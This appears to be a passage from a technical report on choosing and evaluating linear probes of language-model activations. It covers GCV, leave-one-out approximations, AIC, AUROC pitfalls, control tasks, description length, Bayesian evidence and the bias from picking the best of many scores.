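
The eigenvalue predictor did worse even though Wei and colleagues chose its two constants to match the actual errors. Weight length wrongly predicted that error would rise, because fitting more examples required longer weight vectors even as predictions improved.

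The eigenvalues alone were also a poor guide to which features were better. Eigenvalues decayed more slowly in trained networks than in random ones, which means a higher effective dimension, but the trained networks predicted better because the labels lined up more closely with the leading directions. Choosing the layer with the fewest degrees of freedom could therefore favor worse features. GCV avoids this mistake because it uses the components aⱼ, which measure how the labels line up with each direction.

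These results are strong evidence that GCV can estimate error when p is far above n, but weaker evidence about choosing probes. The correlations compare sample sizes and penalties for one set of features at a time, not different layers. Wei and colleagues measured how quickly error fell with more data using the λ that gave the lowest actual error, so that test does not show how well a λ picked by GCV would have done. They report that GCV also worked well on last-layer activations, the closest of their tests to ordinary probing. All the networks were image classifiers, so a researcher working with a language model should check GCV against held-out sentences at a few layers before relying on it.

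#### When the estimate converges

The original proofs for GCV assumed fixed inputs and required df/n to approach zero, so they don't justify using GCV on a probe with df/n = 1. Wei and colleagues prove that GCV approaches Random-X error if the training covariance follows the local Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory. Roughly, this means κ must accurately describe the effect of sampling in every direction.

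Mathematicians have proved the law for features that are linear combinations of independent variables, and many expect it to hold more widely. Wei and colleagues could not test it directly on their networks because it involves the unknown population covariance. They instead tested one of its consequences, that a quantity calculated from the labels should depend on λ and n only through κ, and found close agreement.

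Their proof does not require label noise. In high dimensions, a signal that the probe can't learn affects ridge regression in the same way as noise. GCV can therefore be accurate even when a given claim's label never varies, as with claims about capital cities, where Fixed-X optimism is zero.

However, the bound on GCV's error is roughly proportional to 1/(λ√n), so it gives no guarantee at λ = 0. It also assumes that the mean squared length of the activations and the mean squared label are at most 1. Ignoring constants, the bound for n = 1,000 sentences is about 0.3 at λ = 0.1 and about 3 at λ = 0.01. A bound of 3 is useless, since a probe that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1. Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that GCV is usually much more accurate at small penalties than the bound guarantees.

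### Correlated examples

GCV can fail badly when training examples are related. Suppose the researcher accidentally includes every sentence twice, with the same label each time. The ridge probe, its training error and its degrees of freedom all stay the same, but GCV now divides the degrees of freedom by 2,000 instead of 1,000. For the first layer in the earlier example, the estimates become:

| λ | GCV with every sentence duplicated | Actual Random-X error |
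|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

GCV now selects the smallest penalty and gives it an estimated error of zero. Leave-one-out fails for the same reason. The copy of each left-out sentence is still in the training data.

Activations from different tokens of the same sentence are not exact copies, but they cause a milder form of the problem. If the researcher used all twelve tokens of each sentence, she would have 12,000 activation vectors and n would seem to be well above p, but she would still have only 1,000 independent sentences.

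Atanasov and colleagues studied this kind of dependence with simulated time series. GCV was accurate when the correlation between examples faded almost immediately, but it no longer matched the error on independent examples when the correlation lasted for about 100 time steps. Their corrected version, CorrGCV, multiplies the training error by a larger factor, which depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between examples. Of the versions they tested, only CorrGCV found the best λ in simulations with strong correlations.

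CorrGCV requires an estimate of those correlations. This is easier for a time series in which the correlation depends only on the distance between two points, because the researcher can then average over all pairs at the same distance. But two of its assumptions are doubtful for tokens:

- The label noise must have the same correlations as the activations. If a rater misjudges a sentence, all twelve tokens receive the same wrong label, so their noise is perfectly correlated even though their activations are not. Atanasov and colleagues show that no correction of this type can work in such cases without knowing the noise variance.
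- Every direction in the activations must have the same pattern of correlation. A direction that tracks the topic may barely change within a sentence, while one that tracks the part of speech changes from word to word.

Atanasov and colleagues found that correlated examples made the double descent peak less sharp when the noise had the same correlations, but much larger when the noise was independent.

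Holding out individual tokens at random also makes the measured error too low. Atanasov and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for noise and inputs with matching correlations. If the training examples predict a share ρ of the variance of a test example, the expected error on that example is about (1 − ρ) times the error on an independent one. In one of their simulations, the test point came five steps after the training data in a series whose correlations lasted about 100 steps. That makes ρ about 0.90, so the measured error would be about a tenth of the error on independent data.

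The researcher can avoid these problems by leaving out whole sentences or by using only the last token of each sentence, as in the running example. The second option works only if the sentences are unrelated.

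## Scoring by accuracy, log loss or AUROC instead of squared error

Cp, GCV and their variants estimate squared error, but most probes are classifiers, and researchers usually report accuracy, log loss or AUROC. Log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label.

Some of the earlier methods still work if the researcher fits ridge regression to labels of +1 and −1. GCV estimates the squared error of the outputs as before. The leave-one-out shortcut is more flexible because it gives a left-out output for every sentence. The fraction of these outputs with the correct sign is the exact leave-one-out accuracy, which she gets from a single fit. Logistic regression has no fixed hat matrix, so a logistic probe needs other methods.

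### Covariance penalties for classifiers

Efron extended the optimism theorem to a family of scores that includes accuracy and log loss. Code the labels as 1 and 0, let zᵢ be the probe's output (the log-odds that the label is 1), and let cᵢ be the predicted label, which is 1 if zᵢ is positive. The log loss at sentence i is log(1 + exp(zᵢ)) − yᵢzᵢ. A fresh label changes only the second term, so the expected gap between the fresh and training losses is Cov(yᵢ, zᵢ). The same subtraction works for misclassification, where the loss is yᵢ + cᵢ − 2yᵢcᵢ. Therefore:

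Log-loss optimism = (1/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, zᵢ)

Misclassification optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, cᵢ)

A label adds to the second sum only if changing it and refitting could change the prediction for its own sentence. For logistic regression without a penalty, Efron estimated that sum as:

(2/n) Σ π̂ᵢ(1 − π̂ᵢ) √dᵢ φ(zᵢ/√dᵢ)

Here π̂ᵢ is the fitted probability that the label is 1, dᵢ is the estimated variance of the output zᵢ, and φ is the standard normal density. The density is close to zero unless the output is within two or three standard errors of zero, so most of the optimism comes from sentences near the decision boundary.

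In one of Efron's examples, a logistic regression with two weights used distance to predict whether a football player's kicks would succeed. It misclassified 31 of 100 kicks, and the formula estimated the optimism at 1.2 percentage points. When he refitted it to 20 of the kicks, it misclassified 8 of them, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

Efron also simulated 100 data sets of 20 examples. The true error averaged 34.2% and the training error 25.4%. The formula's estimates of this gap were nearly unbiased. The leave-one-out estimates had a standard deviation more than four times as large. Efron called the comparison somewhat unfair, and leave-one-out did less badly at estimating the true error. The formula also had an advantage because the data came from a logistic model.

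### Akaike's criterion

For log loss, the penalty reduces to a count of weights. Changing a label from 0 to 1 raises its own output by about dᵢ, so Cov(yᵢ, zᵢ) is approximately vᵢdᵢ, where vᵢ = π̂ᵢ(1 − π̂ᵢ). Let V be the diagonal matrix of the vᵢ. Logistic regression estimates the variance of an output as dᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xᵢ, so:

Σ vᵢdᵢ = tr((XᵀVX)⁻¹XᵀVX) = p

The optimism of the average log loss is therefore about p/n. Multiplying the corrected loss by 2n gives Akaike's information criterion:

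AIC = 2 × (total training log loss) + 2p

Suppose a probe on 100 directions has an average training log loss of 0.40 and a probe on 50 directions has 0.43. AIC adds the number of weights divided by the number of sentences, so with 1,000 sentences the corrected values are 0.50 and 0.48, and the smaller probe scores better. Accuracy can't be corrected from the number of weights alone, because two probes with the same number of weights can have different numbers of sentences near the boundary, and therefore different penalties.

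*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) points out that AIC estimates Fixed-X error. Like Cp, it therefore estimates error on new sentences poorly when p is close to n. AIC's approximation also requires a roughly correct logistic model and many more sentences than weights. When each sentence's label never varies, the correct penalty is zero, but AIC still adds p/n.

### Labels with unequal noise

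A binary label that equals 1 with probability π has variance π(1 − π), so the noise variance differs from sentence to sentence, but the usual form of Cp assumes it is constant. Replacing σ² with the average variance keeps Cp accurate unless the sentences with the noisiest labels tend to have unusually high or low leverage.

Luan, Lee and Zhu (2022), in *On Measuring Model Complexity in Heteroscedastic Linear Regression*, deal with unequal variance by multiplying each squared error by a weight wᵢ. Their degrees of freedom are:

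df = Σ (wᵢ/w̄)Hᵢᵢτᵢ

Here w̄ is the average weight, and τᵢ is the noise variance at sentence i divided by the average variance σ². This version of Cp adds 2w̄σ² × df/n to the weighted training error.

The best weights are inversely proportional to the noise variance. With labels of +1 and −1, the variance is 0.36 where 90% of raters agree and 1 where they split evenly. If half the sentences are of each kind, a weighted probe on 100 directions has about 78 degrees of freedom. If each weight is exactly one divided by the variance, the penalty simplifies to 2p/n, the same amount AIC adds to twice the average log loss.

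In their simulations, ignoring unequal variance could lead to the wrong model size and a higher prediction error. But their theory is for continuous responses, and with binary labels the researcher needs to know π to set the weights. A sentence with π = 0.99 should have about 25 times the weight of one with π = 0.5, while a sentence with π = 0.95 should have only about 5 times the weight, so small errors in the estimated probabilities have large effects on the weights. Logistic regression is usually simpler because it accounts for the changing variance as part of the fit.

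### Separable data

None of these penalties helps with the researcher's full activations. If n is no larger than p and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the equations w·xᵢ = tᵢ have a solution for every list of labels tᵢ = ±1. A flat boundary can then separate the two classes perfectly (the data are "linearly separable"), which is why the researcher's probe could reach 100% training accuracy on coin-toss labels.

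Logistic regression without a penalty then has no solution. Suppose a set of weights gives every sentence an output of size 1 with the correct sign. The average log loss is 0.313. Multiplying the weights by 5 lowers it to 0.007, and multiplying them by 10 lowers it to 0.00005. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. Any ridge penalty with λ above zero stops this growth and gives a unique solution.

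Cutting the activations to 500 directions may not prevent separation. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that in 500 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate 1,000 points labeled by coin toss about half the time, and real labels are usually easier to separate.

A probe's training score can be high even when its held-out score is much lower. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) found that penalised logistic probes had a training AUROC of about 1 at every sample size they tried, in a setting where the held-out AUROC with 300 sentences was only about 0.7.

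### Approximate leave-one-out for logistic probes

Exact leave-one-out for a penalised logistic probe requires 1,000 refits. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, replace each refit with one step of Newton's method. The step starts from the full fit, approximates the remaining loss by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature, and jumps to its minimum. With λ scaled as in this report, the procedure is:

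1. Fit the probe to all n sentences and record each output zᵢ and probability π̂ᵢ.
2. Compute vᵢ = π̂ᵢ(1 − π̂ᵢ) and put these values in the diagonal matrix V.
3. Compute H = X(XᵀVX + 2nλI)⁻¹XᵀV. If the probe has an intercept, add a column of ones to X and leave that column out of the penalty.
4. Estimate each left-out output as zᵢ + ((π̂ᵢ − yᵢ)/vᵢ) × Hᵢᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ).
5. Calculate the log loss or accuracy of these outputs.

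For example, suppose the probe outputs 2 for a grammatical sentence, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.88. If Hᵢᵢ is 0.7, the estimated left-out output is 2 − 1.135 × 0.7/0.3 = −0.65. The probability falls to 0.34, so the probe now misclassifies the sentence.

When the probe has a ridge penalty, the sum of the Hᵢᵢ can replace p in AIC too, by the same argument as before. This version still estimates only Fixed-X error.

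When n is smaller than p, an algebraic identity reduces the matrix inversion in step 3 to one of size n × n. The researcher's 320 candidates would need 320 fits and 320 inversions instead of 320,000 fits. She can't reuse one decomposition for every λ, as she could in ridge regression, because V changes with the fit. In Rahnama Rad and Maleki's largest example with real data, where the task was to predict the firing of a rat's neurons, the approximation took 7 seconds and exact leave-one-out took almost 17 hours.

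The approximate and exact leave-one-out log losses provably converge as n and p grow together, assuming normally distributed features and a smooth penalty. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) shows that the exact leave-one-out estimate converges to the error on new examples, even when p exceeds n. For penalties with sharp corners, such as the lasso's, *Theoretical Analysis of Leave-one-out Cross Validation for Non-differentiable Penalties under High-dimensional Settings* (2024) proves that the expected squared gap between the leave-one-out estimate and the error on new examples shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

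The proof for the approximation requires a score that changes smoothly with the output, so it does not cover accuracy. The evidence that the approximation works for accuracy comes from experiments, including lasso logistic regressions with up to ten times as many features as examples. The approximation became worse at extremely small penalties, especially when there were more features than examples. Rahnama Rad and Maleki consider this a minor problem because the best penalty was usually much larger. If the researcher's best penalty λ is the smallest in her grid, she should check it with ordinary cross-validation.

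### When the scores favour different penalties

The λ with the lowest squared error doesn't always have the highest accuracy. Suppose a probe has one feature and an unpenalised intercept. Nine ungrammatical sentences have a feature value of 0, seven grammatical ones have a value of 1, and four grammatical ones have a value of 6. Suppose also that new sentences have the same values in the same proportions, so that overfitting plays no part. Ridge regression on labels of −1 and +1 gives:

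| λ | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 6 | Squared error | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | −0.05 | 1.31 | 0.61 | 65% | 1 |
| 5 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 100% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 55% | 1 |

Squared error is lowest at λ = 0, where the probe misclassifies all seven sentences with a value of 1. A steeper line would classify them correctly, but it would also push the outputs for sentences with a value of 6 further above 1, which raises their squared error. Accuracy is highest at λ = 5. AUROC is the same in every row because every grammatical sentence scores above every ungrammatical one.

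In this example the threshold is the problem, because accuracy rises to 100% if the researcher keeps λ = 0 and calls any output above −0.2 grammatical. She should therefore decide first whether she needs a ranking or yes-or-no decisions. For decisions, a sensible method is to choose λ by held-out log loss and then set the threshold on the validation sentences. Accuracy is a coarse guide to λ, since on 200 sentences it moves in steps of half a percentage point and ignores how close each output was to the threshold. Log loss, however, becomes infinite if the probe gives a correct label a probability of zero. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* avoids this by keeping fitted probabilities between 0.005 and 0.995.

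### Why AUROC needs held-out data

Efron's penalties rely on the fact that each sentence's loss depends on one label. AUROC compares pairs:

AUROC = (number of pairs in which the positive example scores higher)/(n₊n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 500 of each, changing one grammatical sentence's label removes its 500 comparisons with ungrammatical sentences and adds 499 with the other grammatical ones. For each of the 499,500 pairs of sentences, a covariance correction would have to account for how the two labels jointly affect the order of the two outputs. These terms don't sum to a trace or a count of weights, so the researcher needs held-out data.

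Pooling leave-one-out outputs can also give misleading scores. Suppose λ is so large that a ridge probe outputs only the average training label. Leaving out a grammatical sentence makes that average −1/999, and leaving out an ungrammatical one makes it +1/999. Every grammatical sentence then scores below every ungrammatical one, so the AUROC is 0 and the accuracy is 0%, although the probe is no worse than chance on new sentences. The researcher can avoid this by using K-fold cross-validation with the same class proportions in every fold and calculating AUROC within each fold.

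If a probe has learned nothing, its AUROC on separate test data averages 0.5, with a variance of (n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋). For 100 sentences of each class, the standard deviation is 0.041. For cross-validation on all 1,000 sentences, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.018, but this is too low because the folds share training labels. When Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, the actual standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value. To be safe, they multiply the formula's standard deviation by 1.4. With that correction, the researcher would need an AUROC above 0.542 to claim a signal at the 5% level.

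Bates and colleagues found a similar problem with misclassification error. They fitted penalised logistic regressions to 90 examples with 1,000 features, and the usual 90% confidence intervals from cross-validation missed the true error 31% of the time.

### Predicting a probe's AUROC

Because AUROC compares pairs, it also depends on how many examples have labels that the text determines. Hai and Li built a theory around this for probes that detect the gender, race, religion or age group mentioned in a sentence. In their model, a share α of the sentences contain a marker such as "man" or "woman". The activations of marked sentences form two normal clusters, with centres s standard deviations apart along the best direction for separating them. The other sentences are neutral, with activations centred midway between the clusters and random labels. The highest AUROC that any probe can reach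 is then:

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The three terms cover pairs with two, one and no marked sentences, respectively. When s is large, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. With α = 0.3, this gives an AUROC of 0.755, while the highest possible accuracy is 65% if the classes are balanced.

Hai and Li tested the formula on 24 combinations of four attributes and six models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). For each attribute, they wrote 680 marked sentences from templates and 680 neutral ones. They fitted logistic probes to middle-layer activations averaged over tokens, using five-fold cross-validation that kept sentences from the same template context together. They estimated s from the marked sentences alone, then predicted the AUROC of probes on 300 sentences at nine values of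 α.

The average error of these predictions was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst, which was gender in BERT-base. With only marked sentences, every combination had an AUROC of 1.000. At α = 0.3, the formula predicted about 0.755, but the probes reached 0.67 to 0.73. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the limited training data, because the formula describes the best possible probe.

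This is a weaker test of the theory than the small errors suggest, because the estimates of s ranged from 8 to 40 and the formula barely depends on s above 6.6. The predictions therefore depend almost entirely on α, which Hai and Li set themselves by mixing in neutral sentences with random labels. Still, combinations with a larger estimated s tended to have a higher AUROC at α = 0.3, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

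The theory also gives the smallest share of marked sentences that a test can detect half the time. With large s and a 5% significance level, this share is about 1.645/√(3n), or 5.5% for 300 held-out sentences and 3% for 1,000. In simulations where Hai and Li knew s exactly, probes that had to learn their weights needed 2 to 2.5 times that share. If the share is smaller than that, an AUROC near 0.5 is not evidence that the model lacks the information.

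## Limiting probe complexity with control tasks, description length or Bayesian evidence

GCV and cross-validation are used to choose the probe that best predicts new labels. A researcher studying the network may instead limit a probe's complexity so that its accuracy better reflects what the network has computed. Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech. It may succeed because the network has computed the word's role in the sentence. Or the activation may only identify the word, and the probe has memorized which words are nouns and which are verbs. Held-out accuracy does not distinguish these cases, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

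Researchers have proposed three criteria for limiting probe complexity. Selectivity favours probes that learn the real labels but not arbitrary ones. Description length favours activations from which a probe can learn the labels with little data or a simple rule. Bayesian evidence favours the probe whose assumptions, fixed before fitting, made the observed labels most probable.

### Control tasks and selectivity

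Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. They drew these labels from the 45 real part-of-speech tags, in their real proportions. They then fitted the same kind of probe to the real tags and to the random ones, and scored both on other sentences:

Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

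They took activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings, and trained their probes on 39,832 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
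| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that all the default probes, including the linear one, were over-parameterised. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not help. Training on fewer sentences helped, which suggests the real tags took fewer examples to learn than the random ones.

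On a harder task, the most selective probe was not the most accurate. The probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, and the control task arbitrarily gave each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which is linear in each of the two words it compares, scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, but it did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Choosing by selectivity would have lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, and some of that difference may reflect grammatical information that a bilinear probe can't extract. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might prefer a hidden layer for this task.

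### Random labels and degrees of freedom

Degrees of freedom also measure how closely a fit follows its labels. If the labels are independent coin tosses coded as +1 and −1, a linear method with hat matrix H satisfies:

E[(1/n) Σ yᵢŷᵢ] = tr(H)/n = df/n

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, used a similar measure for probes of any kind. They shuffled the labels separately for every occurrence of a word and recorded the probe's accuracy on the shuffled training data.

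A control task differs in that all occurrences of a word share a label and the score comes from new sentences. Suppose 1,000 training examples consist of 100 words that appear ten times each, and the activation reveals only which word it is. Least squares then predicts the average label of each word. It has 100 degrees of freedom, so df/n is 0.1, and its predictions follow independent random labels only weakly. But if each word keeps one random label, the same probe learns all 100 labels and predicts those of new occurrences perfectly.

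The ELMo results also show that low optimism doesn't rule out memorising words. The activations have 1,024 dimensions and the training set has about 950,000 words, so least squares would have a df/n of about 0.001 and almost no optimism. The linear probe still predicted 71.2% of the control tags correctly.

The opposite happens in the running example. A probe on all 4,096 dimensions has a df/n of 1 and can reproduce any labels for its training sentences. But if the researcher gives each sentence its own random label, every probe should score about 50% on new sentences, so selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, which leaves out the repetition that makes the method work. For a grammaticality probe, she could give all sentences ending in the same word the same random label,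 which would test how much the probe can learn from that word alone.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They took the goal of probing to be estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe's expected log loss on new data gives a lower bound:

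Mutual information ≥ uncertainty about the label without the activation − log loss

A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, a probe learning the task is the same thing as the activations encoding it, and there is no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing words is part of knowing a language.

They pointed out that the same argument makes the question almost trivial. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentences do. They conceded that many researchers who use simple probes care about how easily a probe can extract the information, but they left defining ease to future work. This answers much of their objection, because researchers usually use linear probes to test how easily information can be extracted.

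Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction. A probe's log loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe is close to the best possible predictor, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. They also argued that selectivity measured in log loss has nearly the same error as the alternative from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, which replaces the activations with a baseline instead of replacing the labels. But their proof assumes that control labels share no information with the activations, which is false when each word always gets the same control label and can be identified from its activation. Their experiments also support the argument only weakly, since the rank correlation between the two criteria across more than 10,000 probe settings was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language.

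Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report a more damaging result for selectivity in *Probing via Prompting*. Their logistic probe scored 49% on control tags with activations from GPT-2, but 36% when they replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang had already used this dependence to interpret differences between ELMo's layers. Their linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first but 5.4 points more selective, and they suggested that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity is a reasonable guide to choosing a probe for one layer, but a difference in selectivity between layers may only mean that one of them preserves word identity better.

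### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender and receiver fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label takes −log₂ q bits if the probe gives it probability q, so confident correct predictions require few bits.

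Suppose the researcher sends her 1,000 labels in four blocks, using activations from one of two layers. The first block takes one bit per label because there is no trained probe yet.

| Labels sent | Labels used to fit the probe | Bits per label, layer A | Bits, layer A | Bits per label, layer B | Bits, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.95 | 95 |
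| 201–400 | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 240 | 0.40 | 240 |
| Total | | | 540 | | 595 |

The two layers are equally good once the probe has 400 labels, but layer A has the shorter code because its probe learned faster. The code needs no separate penalty for complexity. After the first block, each probe predicts only labels it was not trained on, so errors from overfitting lengthen the code.

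Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which sends the weights and then the labels. Its length is the cost of describing the weights, relative to a prior distribution that both people know, plus the expected log loss. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Online code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Real code | Control code |
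|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

The second layer has higher selectivity, but the first has higher accuracy and a shorter code. With the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Of the ten probe designs tried on the embeddings, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter code.

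They describe code length as stable across probe designs. This held for the real tags, where the online code for the embeddings stayed between 163 and 173 thousand bits. The control code varied much more, from 275 to 438 thousand bits, so the size of the gap between real and random tags still depended on the probe.

*Pareto Probing* objects that description length depends on the prior, which a researcher could choose to favour a particular probe. The online code needs no explicit prior, but it depends on λ, the fitting procedure and the block sizes. Voita and Titov sent the first 0.1% of their labels, about 950 words, without a probe. For the researcher, 0.1% would be one sentence, and the probe's first few predictions after training on it would be almost worthless. She should use larger blocks, keep them the same for every layer, and average over several random orders of the sentences.

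Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues prefer to report the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity rather than a single number. They found that requiring very simple probes led to the absurd result that a code identifying only the word beat the language model BERT at part-of-speech tagging. They blamed the task, since giving each word its usual tag was already 86% accurate in English, and recommended harder tasks such as reconstructing a sentence's full grammatical structure.

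### Bayesian evidence

Bayesian evidence is the probability of the observed labels under a model, averaged over the prior distribution of its weights. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, used it to choose both the probe and the activations. A very rigid probe assigns a low probability to most sets of labels, while a very flexible one spreads its probability over so many sets that the observed one gets little.

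Ridge regression has an exact formula. Suppose the label noise is normal with variance σ², and each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²/(nλ). The most probable weights are then the ridge solution with penalty λ. Averaging over the weights makes the labels jointly normal with covariance σ²(I + XXᵀ/(nλ)). With dⱼ and aⱼ defined as for GCV (the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n and the labels' components along its eigenvectors), the log evidence is:

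log p(y) = −½ Σ [λaⱼ²/(σ²(dⱼ + λ)) + log(1 + dⱼ/λ) + log(2πσ²)]

The first term measures misfit and grows with λ. The second is a charge for flexibility and shrinks with λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best penalty:

λ = σ² × df/(n‖w‖²)

Both df and the fitted weights w depend on λ, so the researcher guesses λ, fits the probe, updates λ and repeats until λ converges. She can also choose σ² by maximising the evidence.

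Take the earlier layer with 100 large directions, 3,996 small ones and σ² = 0.4. Large-sample formulas give these averages per label, leaving out the constant:

| λ | Misfit | Flexibility charge | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.921 | 1.033 |
| 1 | 0.397 | 0.267 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.816 | 0.053 | 0.869 |

The evidence is highest at λ = 1, the value GCV also selected, and on a finer grid it peaks at about 1.2. The two criteria differ for very small penalties. As λ approaches zero with σ² fixed, the flexibility term in the evidence grows without limit, while GCV gave the exact fit a fairly low error of 0.57. The evidence depends on the prior that λ sets, and a tiny λ makes enormous weights plausible under that prior, even if the fitted weights are small.

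The evidence p(y) is the probability of all the labels, which equals the product of each label's probability given the earlier ones. So −log₂ p(y) is the description length of the labels under an online code in which a Bayesian probe updates after every label.

Logistic probes have no exact formula for the evidence, so Immer and colleagues approximated the distribution of the weights by a normal one centred on the best fit. They compared linear probes with probes that had one or two hidden layers, and used the evidence to set the penalties. Probes with hidden layers usually did better on tasks about single words and pairs of words. Even linear probes could overfit. On German part-of-speech tags, the gap between their training and test loss widened as the penalty weakened. Immer and colleagues scored each set of activations by the highest evidence that any probe reached on it. By that measure,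 fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, beat BERT on all the Turkish tasks about single words.

The objection about priors also applies here. Immer and colleagues reply that they consider a broad family of probes and let the data choose among them. This makes the result less dependent on any one prior, but it still depends on the family. A single λ applies the same penalty in every direction, which amounts to assuming that the weights are of similar size, so rescaling some dimensions changes the evidence. Immer and colleagues also tried a separate penalty for each weight, which effectively removed many weights from the probe. With 4,096 penalties and 1,000 labels, a researcher could overfit the penalties.

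### The best of many layers

Reporting the best of many layers still inflates the score under all three criteria, because each score depends partly on luck. Selectivity can make this worse, because the control accuracy adds its own noise. Hewitt and Liang chose some probe settings by their selectivity on the development set and reported the selectivity on that same set. The set had about 40,000 words, so luck probably added little, but it could add much more with the researcher's 200 validation sentences.

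Description length can partly correct for choosing the best of many probes. The receiver must know which layer the sender used, and naming one of 32 layers takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Naming one of 320 combinations of layer and penalty takes about 8.3 bits. Adding those bits to the length of the shortest code accounts for the search when a researcher claims that the activations compress the labels. The Bayesian equivalent is to give each of the 32 layers a prior probability of 1/32. Neither step corrects the chosen probe's accuracy, which the researcher still has to measure on sentences not used to choose it.

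## Calculating how much picking the best score inflates it

The lowest Cp value tends to be too low, and so does the lowest value in any list of unbiased error estimates. Researchers can calculate the average size of this bias for some kinds of search, but can only find a limit on it for others.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Let Ê_s be the estimate for candidate s, and let Err_s be that candidate's true expected error. For every candidate t:

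E[min Ê_s] ≤ E[Ê_t] = Err_t

Therefore E[min Ê_s] ≤ min Err_t

The first line holds because the lowest estimate is never above the estimate for t. The second follows because t could be any candidate, including the best one. Neither line requires the scores to be independent or the noise to be normal.

The argument compares the lowest estimate with the error of the best candidate, but the researcher will use the candidate she picked, which may be a different one. Tibshirani and Rosset therefore define excess optimism as:

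Excess optimism = Err_picked − E[min Ê_s]

Err_picked is the expected error of fitting every candidate, picking the one with the lowest error estimate, and predicting with it. If the researcher knew the excess optimism, she could add it to that lowest error estimate to get an unbiased estimate of Err_picked.

Excess optimism also limits how much she loses by picking from noisy scores. Since E[min Ê_s] is at most Err_best, the error of the best fixed choice:

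Err_picked − Err_best ≤ Err_picked − E[min Ê_s] = excess optimism

If the excess optimism is 0.02, her procedure's expected error is at most 0.02 above that of the best candidate. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased, so it also works for errors measured on held-out data. The bound holds approximately for cross-validation, whose estimates are slightly biased.

When she picks by held-out error, excess optimism can't be negative, because her pick's true error can't be lower than the best candidate's. When she picks by a covariance penalty, the training labels determine both the weights and which probe wins, so the procedure could in principle beat every fixed candidate. Tibshirani and Rosset doubt that this happens. They proved that excess optimism is nonnegative for the three families of methods they studied, but found no general proof.

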